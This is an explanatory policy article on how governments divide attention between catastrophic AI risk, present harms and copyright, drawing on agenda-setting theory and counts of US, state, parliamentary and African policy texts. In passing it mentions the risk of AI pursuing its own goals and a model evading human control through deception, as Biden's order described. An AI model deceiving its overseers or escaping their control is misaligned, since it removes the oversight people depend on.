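# How governments weigh catastrophic AI risk against present harms and copyright

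## What does it mean for a government to weigh one AI risk against another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of laws, budgets, standards and official decisions that governments use to respond to AI systems. It was the concern of a fairly small group of specialists until late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, legislatures, regulators and heads of government have taken up many complaints and fears about AI. Some concern what AI already does, such as unfairly rejecting job applicants or imitating a political candidate's voice. Others concern what more capable systems might do, including killing very large numbers of people. Writers, musicians and artists have a separate complaint, that companies copied their work to build AI systems.

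Policymakers always face more problems than they have attention and resources for, as Signé notes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), so only some problems reach the agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon defined an agenda as the list of subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention at any given time" (quoted in the college textbook *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). A government's AI policy agenda, then, is the set of AI problems it is actively working on. A government weighs one AI risk against another when it decides, often without announcing it, how much of that work each risk gets.

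### The competing concerns

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, or damage on a comparable scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. For example, a chatbot could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers and laboratory heads press this concern, as do nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats the institute's writing as typical of the existential-risk camp. It also examines the rival outlooks of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to people now, and the investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist who sees delay itself as the danger.

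The harm from misinformation is better documented. According to Iluobe and Selvan's essay on African governments' AI policies, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. Election officials and journalists raise this concern, as do politicians, whose faces and voices are often faked.

Safety standards are rules on how developers must test a system and how reliable it must be. The typical failure is a chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because it was trained on poor data. Product regulators, engineers and standards bodies tend to lead on safety standards. Privacy and civil rights concerns include a hiring program that learns from past decisions to mark down women. Civil liberties groups, trade unions and data protection authorities usually raise these concerns. Copyright concerns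 include a company copying a novelist's books into its training data without asking. Authors' societies, publishers and record companies speak for copyright holders.

In this debate, "present harms" are those that AI systems already cause, including discrimination, privacy breaches, fraud, deepfakes and misinformation. Copyright fits the label less well because the parties disagree about whether the copying is wrong at all.

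### Five things that "weight" can mean

A minister who says that extinction is the gravest AI risk has given that risk weight in one sense, and the cheapest one. Legislators give a risk weight in a second sense when they introduce bills about it, though most bills die. Binding duties, which companies must obey, are a third. Money and staff are a fourth, and enforcement, the actual investigating and fining of those who break the rules, is a fifth. These need not agree. Consider an invented country in a single year:

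| Concern | Ministers' speeches mainly about it | Bills introduced | Binding duties in force | Budget (millions) | Enforcement cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 40 | 3 | 2 | 70 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 22 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Safety standards | 18 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 12 |
| Privacy and civil rights | 12 | 15 | 11 | 40 | 31 |
| Copyright | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Catastrophic risk ranks first in speeches and budget, but last in bills and enforcement. Misinformation ranks first in bills, safety standards in duties, and privacy and civil rights in enforcement. Critics can therefore accurately cite the speeches to argue that this government neglects discrimination for science fiction, or the empty enforcement column to argue that it does nothing about catastrophe.

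Averaging each concern's rank over the five columns does not settle the order, because it counts a speech as much as a prosecution, which hardly anyone believes is right. On that average, privacy and civil rights come first at 2.2, followed by misinformation and safety standards, tied at 2.6, catastrophic risk at 3.2 and copyright at 4.4. The columns themselves can also mislead. A lack of enforcement cases may mean that the regulator was idle or that nobody broke the two duties. Copyright looks neglected partly because owners can sue for themselves, and ministries' figures don't include those lawsuits.

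Real governments show the same divergence. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compared what Americans told the pollster Gallup was the country's most important problem with what Washington did about each issue over roughly half a century. A correlation of 1 means that two series move in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Averaged across issues, the correlation with public concern was 0.37 for the president's State of the Union speeches, 0.32 for congressional hearings and 0.30 for bills, but only 0.14 for executive orders and 0.13 for enacted statutes. They attribute the drop mainly to friction, since a statute needs the agreement of two chambers and a president, while a speech needs only one willing speaker. On welfare, the correlation was positive for the speeches (0.47) but negative for bills (−0.38). These figures measure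 responsiveness to the public, which is not quite the same as weight, but they are a good reason not to treat one channel as a proxy for another.

How prominent safety appears in a country's AI policy can depend on which sources are examined. Iluobe and Selvan graded its prominence in national AI strategies as "high" for Nigeria and "medium" for South Africa. In speeches and press statements, Nigeria scored "medium" and South Africa "medium-high". They add that strategies often include goals that governments lack the capacity to carry out, so neither ranking is much evidence of enforcement.

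### Where the present ends and catastrophe begins

Any such table also depends on how its maker sorts the risks, and people who study AI disagree on the sorting. A harm can be both present and catastrophic, because "present" refers to whether it has begun and "catastrophic" to how bad it could get.

Cyberattacks best show how hard it is to separate present harms from catastrophic risks. An attack that locks one hospital's records is clearly a present harm, but the same technique used against a national power grid might kill thousands. Iluobe and Selvan class AI-assisted cybercrime as a "proximate" risk, meaning a near-term one that domestic regulation can partly manage, and reserve "structural" for risks such as the concentration of power in a few firms or states. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead sort risks by intent, with accidents under safety and deliberate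 attacks under security, but they note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a widely used expert survey of the field, includes malicious use under safety. The experts polled by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe of 24 AI risks.

The poll by Saeri and colleagues blurs the line between catastrophic risk and present harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants ranked both false information and dangerous AI capabilities among the top five risks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and firms carried on as usual.

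The result depends heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If ten million people each lost $10,000 to AI-assisted fraud, their combined losses would reach the financial threshold without any single catastrophic event. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent also values a death at $100,000, whereas US agencies have customarily valued a prevented death in the millions of dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and they present the percentages as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. The result is therefore weak evidence that fraud or false information will cause mass death, but better evidence that specialists do not regard the familiar harms as small.

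How a government's spending is sorted can change which risk appears to receive the most money. Suppose half of the invented country's 70 million for catastrophic risk pays for a unit that defends against AI cyberattacks. If an auditor files that unit under privacy and civil rights instead, the total for catastrophic risk falls to 35 million and the total for privacy and civil rights rises to 75 million. Privacy and civil rights becomes the largest category, although actual spending has not changed.

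### Why attention moves

Political scientists had theories of how problems rise and fall on agendas long before anyone legislated about AI. The oldest still in common use is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). It has five stages. First, a bad condition exists, but only experts or interest groups worry about it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also euphoric about the prospect of a quick solution. Third, people learn what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Fourth, people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and interest declines. Fifth, the issue enters a long period of little attention with occasional revivals, though the agencies and programmes founded at the peak usually survive.

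Downs thought that problems go through this cycle when they hurt a minority, when the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful few, and when they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Biased hiring software fits all three conditions fairly well, so the theory would predict a burst of concern followed by neglect. Catastrophic risk fits less neatly. It threatens everyone, and it is exciting enough that films about it draw large audiences, but almost nobody is suffering from it yet. One would expect alarm to come easily and to fade once people saw what they would give up by slowing AI development. The theory also implies that governments will create new AI offices when concern peaks, and that the offices will outlast the peak. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found support for this timing in earlier American policy, where government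 reorganisation peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern.

Kingdon's account, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, puts less weight on public boredom and more on coincidence. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking runs in separate streams of problems, policies and politics. In the problem stream, officials notice conditions through statistics or disasters. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine solutions, often for years and sometimes before there is a problem for them to solve. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the national mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly.

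For AI, this predicts that the gravest risk will not necessarily be the one that gets a law. A concern with a finished bill, such as a ban on deepfake pornography, should become law before a larger concern with no agreed remedy, because attention will have moved on by the time a bill for the larger one is drafted. Campaigners already plan this way. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the commentator Leicht advised anyone who wanted an American AI law to prepare for the period right after the midterm elections, before the primaries close the window. The politics stream is hard to forecast, however, when parties have not yet taken sides. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, and Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how partisanship develops.

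Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a single theory, punctuated equilibrium, to explain why policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the outline for their later book, starts with civilian nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter"; two decades later they thought nuclear power dangerous and somehow devious. While its image was favourable, a small community of officials and industry experts ran policy undisturbed, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Once opponents linked the technology with danger, outsiders in Congress and elsewhere claimed a say and the monopoly began to collapse.

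Limited attention drives the mechanism. Specialist communities can handle thousands of issues in parallel, making small adjustments to each, but a president or a whole legislature takes up only one or a few at a time. An issue that reaches this upper level can change very fast because press coverage, public worry and hearings reinforce one another. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after all three had risen together. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in US budgets from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, yearly changes in sixty categories of spending included far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more enormous ones.

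On this account, most AI rules should barely change for years while data protection authorities and copyright offices administer them, and then policy on one issue should change suddenly and create new institutions. The claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms would hold, if at all, mainly at the upper level, where government takes up issues one at a time. But Baumgartner and colleagues admit that the theory cannot predict when policy on a particular issue will change suddenly, which makes the theory hard to refute with a case as recent as AI.

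The same problem may look like a question of innovation to one committee and of civil rights to another, and campaigners who lose in one venue try the next. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones trace the American tobacco settlement largely to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied. If a national legislature fails to act on an AI risk, we should therefore expect campaigners to take it to states and courts.

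### The legal terms that decide who decides

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, closes such a route. Its effect depends on what replaces the state laws. A strict national rule can raise protection everywhere, while a bare prohibition on state rules leaves nothing in their place. Leicht describes Executive Order 14365 as an attempt to preempt state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) after similar attempts had failed in Congress.

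Copyright doctrine partly determines the venue. In the United States, fair use permits some copying of protected works without permission, and judges decide case by case what qualifies. They consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. A company that trains a model on novels may therefore not know whether it acted lawfully until a court rules years later.

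A text and data mining exception settles more of the question in advance. It is a rule in copyright law that lets people copy works for computer analysis without a licence, and the legislature fixes who may use it and for what. Some exceptions cover only research. Others also cover commercial use but include an opt-out, so developers may train on a work unless the rights holder objects. The opt-out shifts the burden of acting from the developer to the rights holder. A photographer who does nothing has in effect agreed, though the same silence would count as refusal if the law required a licence. To refuse, she must object in a way that the companies' software can detect.

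## How is attention divided across AI laws, bills and debates?

Bills and laws are easier to count than enforcement or political will, because governments publish them. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 684 US federal documents on AI mention each of 24 types of risk. The documents include bills, statutes, executive orders and agency papers, and come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each document's last major step, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

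### Mentions and detail in US federal documents

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each document and scored it from 1 to 3 for each risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it gave the risk no more than a few sentences and no specific measures, and 3 if it set out explicit measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. Breadth of coverage is the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3. Depth is the share of documents that mention the risk that score 3. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 112 documents mention the risk (a breadth of 16.4 per cent), and 48 of those score 3 (a depth of 42.9 per cent).

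| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
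| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

System security, meaning weaknesses that let someone break into or manipulate an AI system, ranks first in both mentions and detailed measures. The order of the other risks depends on which of the two is counted. Privacy appears in 72 more documents than weapons and mass harm, yet each has 48 documents with detailed measures. Federal texts often mention privacy in passing. They mention weapons and discrimination less often, but are more likely to propose something specific when they do. Among the common risks, the gap between mentions and detailed measures is widest for the AI race, the danger that competition will push developers or states to release unsafe systems. It appears in 251 documents, of which only 41 set out measures in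 detail.

Only ten documents in six years, or 1.5 per cent of the total, cover in detail the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. This is the risk people in the debate about catastrophe have in mind when they speak of losing control of AI. Federal texts on catastrophic risk mostly focus on what people might do with AI or what a system is capable of.

One document can mention several risks, so adding up the rows to compare catastrophic risk with present harms counts some documents more than once. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and AI pursuing its own goals have 273 mentions between them. These could come from as few as 123 documents, if the mentions overlap completely, or as many as 273, if they never do, which is 18 to 40 per cent of the total. The same calculation for discrimination, privacy, fraud, disinformation and false information (91 mentions) gives a range of 27 to 95 per cent. More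 documents probably mention present harms than catastrophic risk, but the ranges overlap, so the published totals are not enough to prove it.

Devaluation of human effort is the category closest to creators' concerns. It covers AI systems that undermine livelihoods by reproducing human creativity, such as art, music or writing. Only 16 documents mention it, and none includes detailed measures. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector has 47 mentions, 12 of them detailed, compared with 415 mentions for national security.

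Both figures probably understate the attention that creators get. The arts sector in this classification centres on live performance, exhibitions and leisure. Producers of "cultural products", such as publishers and record companies, belong to the information sector, which has 310 mentions and also includes telecommunications and data processing. The list of 24 risks has no category for copyright. A bill that required developers to disclose their training data might count under lack of transparency, which has 163 mentions, or not at all.

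Hung and colleagues also compared each sector's coverage with its vulnerability, as rated by experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled. For each risk, Hung and colleagues converted the sector's rating from a five-point scale to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to AI fraud, which converts to 1, but only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Across all the risks, finance had the widest gap of the 14 sectors.

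That is a reason to look more closely at finance, but it is not proof of neglect. Banks are already subject to extensive general regulation that is not in the archive. The method also makes most gaps positive, since no sector could plausibly appear in every document.

### How far to trust the federal counts

AGORA collects texts that address AI directly and leaves out most general laws, even those that bind AI companies. This omission affects its coverage of discrimination and copyright, because US civil rights statutes and the Copyright Act apply to AI without naming it. A low count for discrimination may therefore mean either that legislators neglected it or that they thought existing law already dealt with it.

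The archive also mixes proposed and enacted texts, and the study gives every document equal weight. A major executive order counts no more than a bill that died in committee, or than a section of a flood-monitoring law that creates research fellowships at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible topic. The counts measure what officials wrote about, which is weak evidence of what they prioritized.

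The classifier may also be unreliable. The method began as a pilot by Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET, whose researchers took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model on more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which leads the mapping, warns that the model tends to overstate how much texts cover risks when they use governance language. According to an older page, the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the category's high ranking is unusable. Hung and colleagues rank governance failure second of the 24 risks, with 267 mentions, but that result deserves little trust unless someone checks it by hand.

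One table in the study also swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons. This is probably a printing error, but if the classifier used the swapped definitions, the fraud and weapons rows should trade places.

Classifying the same archive differently can change the results. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) used three systems to sort 883 AGORA documents by their main purpose. The systems produced broadly similar counts for competition, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. They differed on which documents were mainly about safety and which about national security, because language on cybersecurity fits both. Even the 20 documents that the researchers had chosen as models of safety policy scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). Small differences between similar categories in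 any such count are therefore best ignored, but the gap between 332 mentions and 16 is too large to be explained by overlapping categories.

### What state committees discuss and what states enact

American states rank the risks differently. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 of these had published reports. The study coded the reports by hand for the same 24 risks. Eleven of the 18 reports mention unfair discrimination, nine mention disinformation and surveillance, and eight mention privacy. Three mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, two mention dangerous capabilities, two mention the devaluation of human effort, and none mentions AI pursuing its own goals.

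Weapons and mass harm come up more often than discrimination in the federal documents, but in the state reports discrimination comes up nearly four times as often as they do. The division of powers probably explains much of this difference. The federal government is responsible for defence, which features heavily in the federal archive, while states run public services and regulate insurance and many professions. The percentages are not comparable between the two studies, because a committee report can run to 100 pages and list every concern its members heard, while a bill often has a single purpose.

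The committees also discussed AI's benefits for their states more fully than its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each of the 18 reports from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed benefits, and again on risks, in nine areas of life. The highest possible total for an area was therefore 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The reports mentioned no risks for agriculture. The remedies they proposed were often vague, and several reports recommended further study or another committee.

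Bills show more directly what state legislators were willing to sponsor. The tracking service MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*). *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports how a University of Florida project sorted the 2025 bills by subject. A fifth concerned the government's own use of AI. Consumer protection came next with 113 bills, then transparency and labelling with 91, then a group covering child safety and biometrics, including deepfakes. These subjects account for more than half of all the bills, and neither catastrophic risk nor copyright is among them.

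These totals depend on the definition of an AI bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) found 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, roughly a sixth of MultiState's total. Estimates of the number of laws enacted that year range from about 100, in Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's article, to 159, from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

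The number of bills can also exaggerate how many legislators came to a concern independently, because many bills on one subject may draw much of their text from a few originals. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, examined 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 and traced language that drafters had copied from one bill to another.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) describes how states moved in 2025 from sweeping AI frameworks to narrower bills, many of them about transparency. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. States also passed 28 laws on data centres, almost the same number as in the first half of 2025.

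Legislators were most active in 2026 on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. They introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14, most of which built on laws that California and New York had passed in 2025. At least six other laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. The only new law on frontier models by 1 July was a Connecticut provision to protect whistleblowers, although Illinois legislators had passed a broader bill.

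Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, even though discrimination was the risk that the state committees mentioned most often. How often a risk is mentioned can therefore be a poor guide to whether legislation follows. Chatbots that endanger children may have been easier to legislate against because the harm is easy to recognise and both parties wanted to act. Federal pressure may have mattered too, since Executive Order 14365 exempted state rules on child safety and data centres from preemption.

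### How a topic can lose share and still grow

A new concern can appear in speeches before it appears in bills. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a multilingual list of search terms to find 19,411 that might concern AI or automation, then used a language model to identify 5,317 that connected the technology with work (jobs, skills, wages or productivity). AI speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026, and the work-related share of AI speeches rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent.

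It would be easy to conclude that jobs had pushed other AI topics aside. For every 100,000 parliamentary speeches, however, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| Per 100,000 speeches | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI speeches | 1,060 | 1,700 |
| AI speeches connected with work | 191 | 575 |
| Other AI speeches | 869 | 1,125 |
| Other speeches as a share of AI speeches | 82.0% | 66.2% |

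Speeches about AI and work tripled. Other AI speeches increased by about 29 per cent, even though their share of the AI debate fell by almost 16 percentage points. Because the total number of AI speeches grew by 60 per cent, a topic's share could fall by as much as 38 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to 6.2 per cent, before parliaments were discussing it less often than in 2023. Anyone who argues that one AI risk has displaced another therefore needs to know how much attention each received as well as its share of the total.

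The example is approximate. The figures for 2026 cover only four months, and the search terms were deliberately broad, so some of the "AI speeches" are not about AI. The other speeches cover a mix of topics, so attention to deepfakes could have risen while attention to privacy fell. The work-related classification is better supported than the federal mapping, since it agreed with a human coder on 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches. Agreement was 85.8 per cent on a second set of 190 speeches, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

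Of the responses these speeches proposed, 55.2 per cent were to enable or invest in AI, 21.8 per cent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 per cent to provide training, and 2.3 per cent to compensate people who lose out. Party families differed only modestly in how much they talked about AI and work, but far more in how they viewed AI's effect on work. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right mostly presented it as an opportunity.

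Creators were far more visible in these speeches than in the US federal documents. Among proposals for regulation, the largest theme was protecting copyright, the creative sector and the media, at 36.1 per cent. Safeguards against job loss followed at 27.2 per cent, and rules on algorithmic management and human oversight came last at 13.0 per cent. Regulation made up only about a fifth of all proposals, so the copyright, creative sector and media theme accounts for roughly 8 per cent of the total. Chueri and Törnberg found these themes by grouping summaries of the speeches by computer, and they treat the result as exploratory. Even so, their study set out to examine work, and it found legislators talking about artists and journalists. Their complaint is partly about their jobs, which a count that classifies copyright only as intellectual property would miss.

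### Development first in African governments' plans

Iluobe and Selvan's essay on African governments shows an even clearer preference for AI's benefits over its risks. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. All fourteen strategies rated high for their emphasis on economic development. On safety, two rated high (Nigeria and Morocco), five medium-high, one medium and six low. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety, but its leaders' speeches rated low. "Our slumber worries me more than AI," its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026.

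When these governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to the concentration of power or to the risks of increasingly capable frontier models. They suggest this is because near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit regulators' existing powers, whereas even a government that takes the larger risks seriously may not know what to do about them. This explanation may apply well beyond Africa. The larger risks also call for international agreement, and only one African country belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes.

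Poverty is another possible explanation. A government short of hospitals and electricity might reasonably postpone work on AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this, but object that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening, and that dependence on foreign technology becomes harder to undo each year. Their evidence is better suited to showing what governments emphasise than why. It rests on their own reading of a small set of documents, limited partly by language. They included speeches only where AI was the main subject, so they would have left out a minister's remarks on deepfakes in a speech about elections.

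## Why did catastrophic risk rise on government agendas in 2023 and fall in 2025?

Catastrophic risk rose and then fell on government agendas within about two years. Counts that pool several years of documents cannot show when such changes happened. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union jointly warned that AI might cause "catastrophic" harm. In February 2026, nearly all of them endorsed a joint declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

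### How the concern reached heads of government

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

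The statement, which offered no evidence and proposed no policy, had an effect because of who signed it, and especially because people building the technology were calling it dangerous. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary said more generally that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Within two weeks, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to hearing about the dangers of AI agency from people who had invested billions in AI companies, and Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had said on the day of release that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

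In Anthony Downs's account of public attention, a dramatic event triggers public alarm. For AI, that event was the release of a product that millions of people could try at home. This probably made warnings about its successors easier to believe, even though there had been no AI disaster by 2023.

In April 2023, before the extinction statement, the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce that would initially focus on public services, according to UKAuthority. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the body's successive names as the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce and, by November, the AI Safety Institute. The center maintains that the body's purpose never changed, which is hard to reconcile with its initial focus on public services. More likely, ministers already had money and a team when alarm about catastrophic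 risk grew, and redirected them to address it.

### What Biden's order covered

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the world's first AI safety summit. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it the same way. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as the first harms, followed by damage to workers and to competition, and then risks to national security.

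The most exact provisions covered "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained, general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such a threat: a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it might find and exploit software flaws automatically, or it might evade human control through deception.

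Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication.

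As an interim threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so Biden was aiming at the very largest projects.

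The order also covered everyday uses of AI. Biden told the attorney general to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and police surveillance. The labour department had to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire, and the housing department had to explain how screening tenants by algorithm could break fair housing law. The health department had to plan how people denied a public benefit by an automated system could appeal to a human.

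The order required studies of AI's effects on the labour market and of how agencies could help workers who lost their jobs to AI, as well as a set of good practices for employers. Biden promised lawful and secure handling of personal data, and encouraged independent regulators to use all their powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. He also requested recommendations on copyright, to follow a study by the Copyright Office.

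The order covered more subjects related to present harms, but its new demands on AI developers mainly concerned dangerous models. Developers had to report on these models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Most of the provisions on discrimination and jobs called only for guidance or reports from agencies. This difference in force is weak evidence of a difference in concern, because discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, while no law had required a laboratory to tell anyone about a training run. A president also cannot create civil rights by decree, and can only encourage regulators that are independent of him.

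### Bletchley and the British institute

Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). One paragraph of the declaration lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues to address, and calls all of them "critically important". The next covers the danger that people will misuse frontier models or lose control of them, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It mentions the potential for "catastrophic" harm, and also includes disinformation as a risk that frontier models might amplify.

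The Bletchley declaration named a balanced set of risks, but its follow-up plans focused on frontier models. The signatories welcomed work already under way on bias and privacy in other international bodies, while setting their own agenda for frontier models, with shared research, safety testing and further summits.

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit as a research body with no power to regulate. Its mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, and the government quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the occasional value of taking science fiction seriously. The institute's original remit also included present harms. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was to evaluate misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. In the launch announcement the government mentioned tools to check training data for bias,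 and Government Business's *UK launches AI Safety Institute* described a range of risks from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk".

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The legal database CounselStack lists the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the 59th entry in a list of cancelled Biden measures. The White House described the whole list as "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", a phrase that does not single out AI safety.

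Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

When the summit series reached Paris on 10 and 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making AI good for workers.

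Two of these sound like present harms, but Biden's order used "bias" to mean unfair treatment of people in hiring or housing, while Vance's speech used it to mean a political slant in what AI systems produce. Vance also acknowledged some dangers. He accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to strengthen their armies, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

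In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their main AI bodies. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

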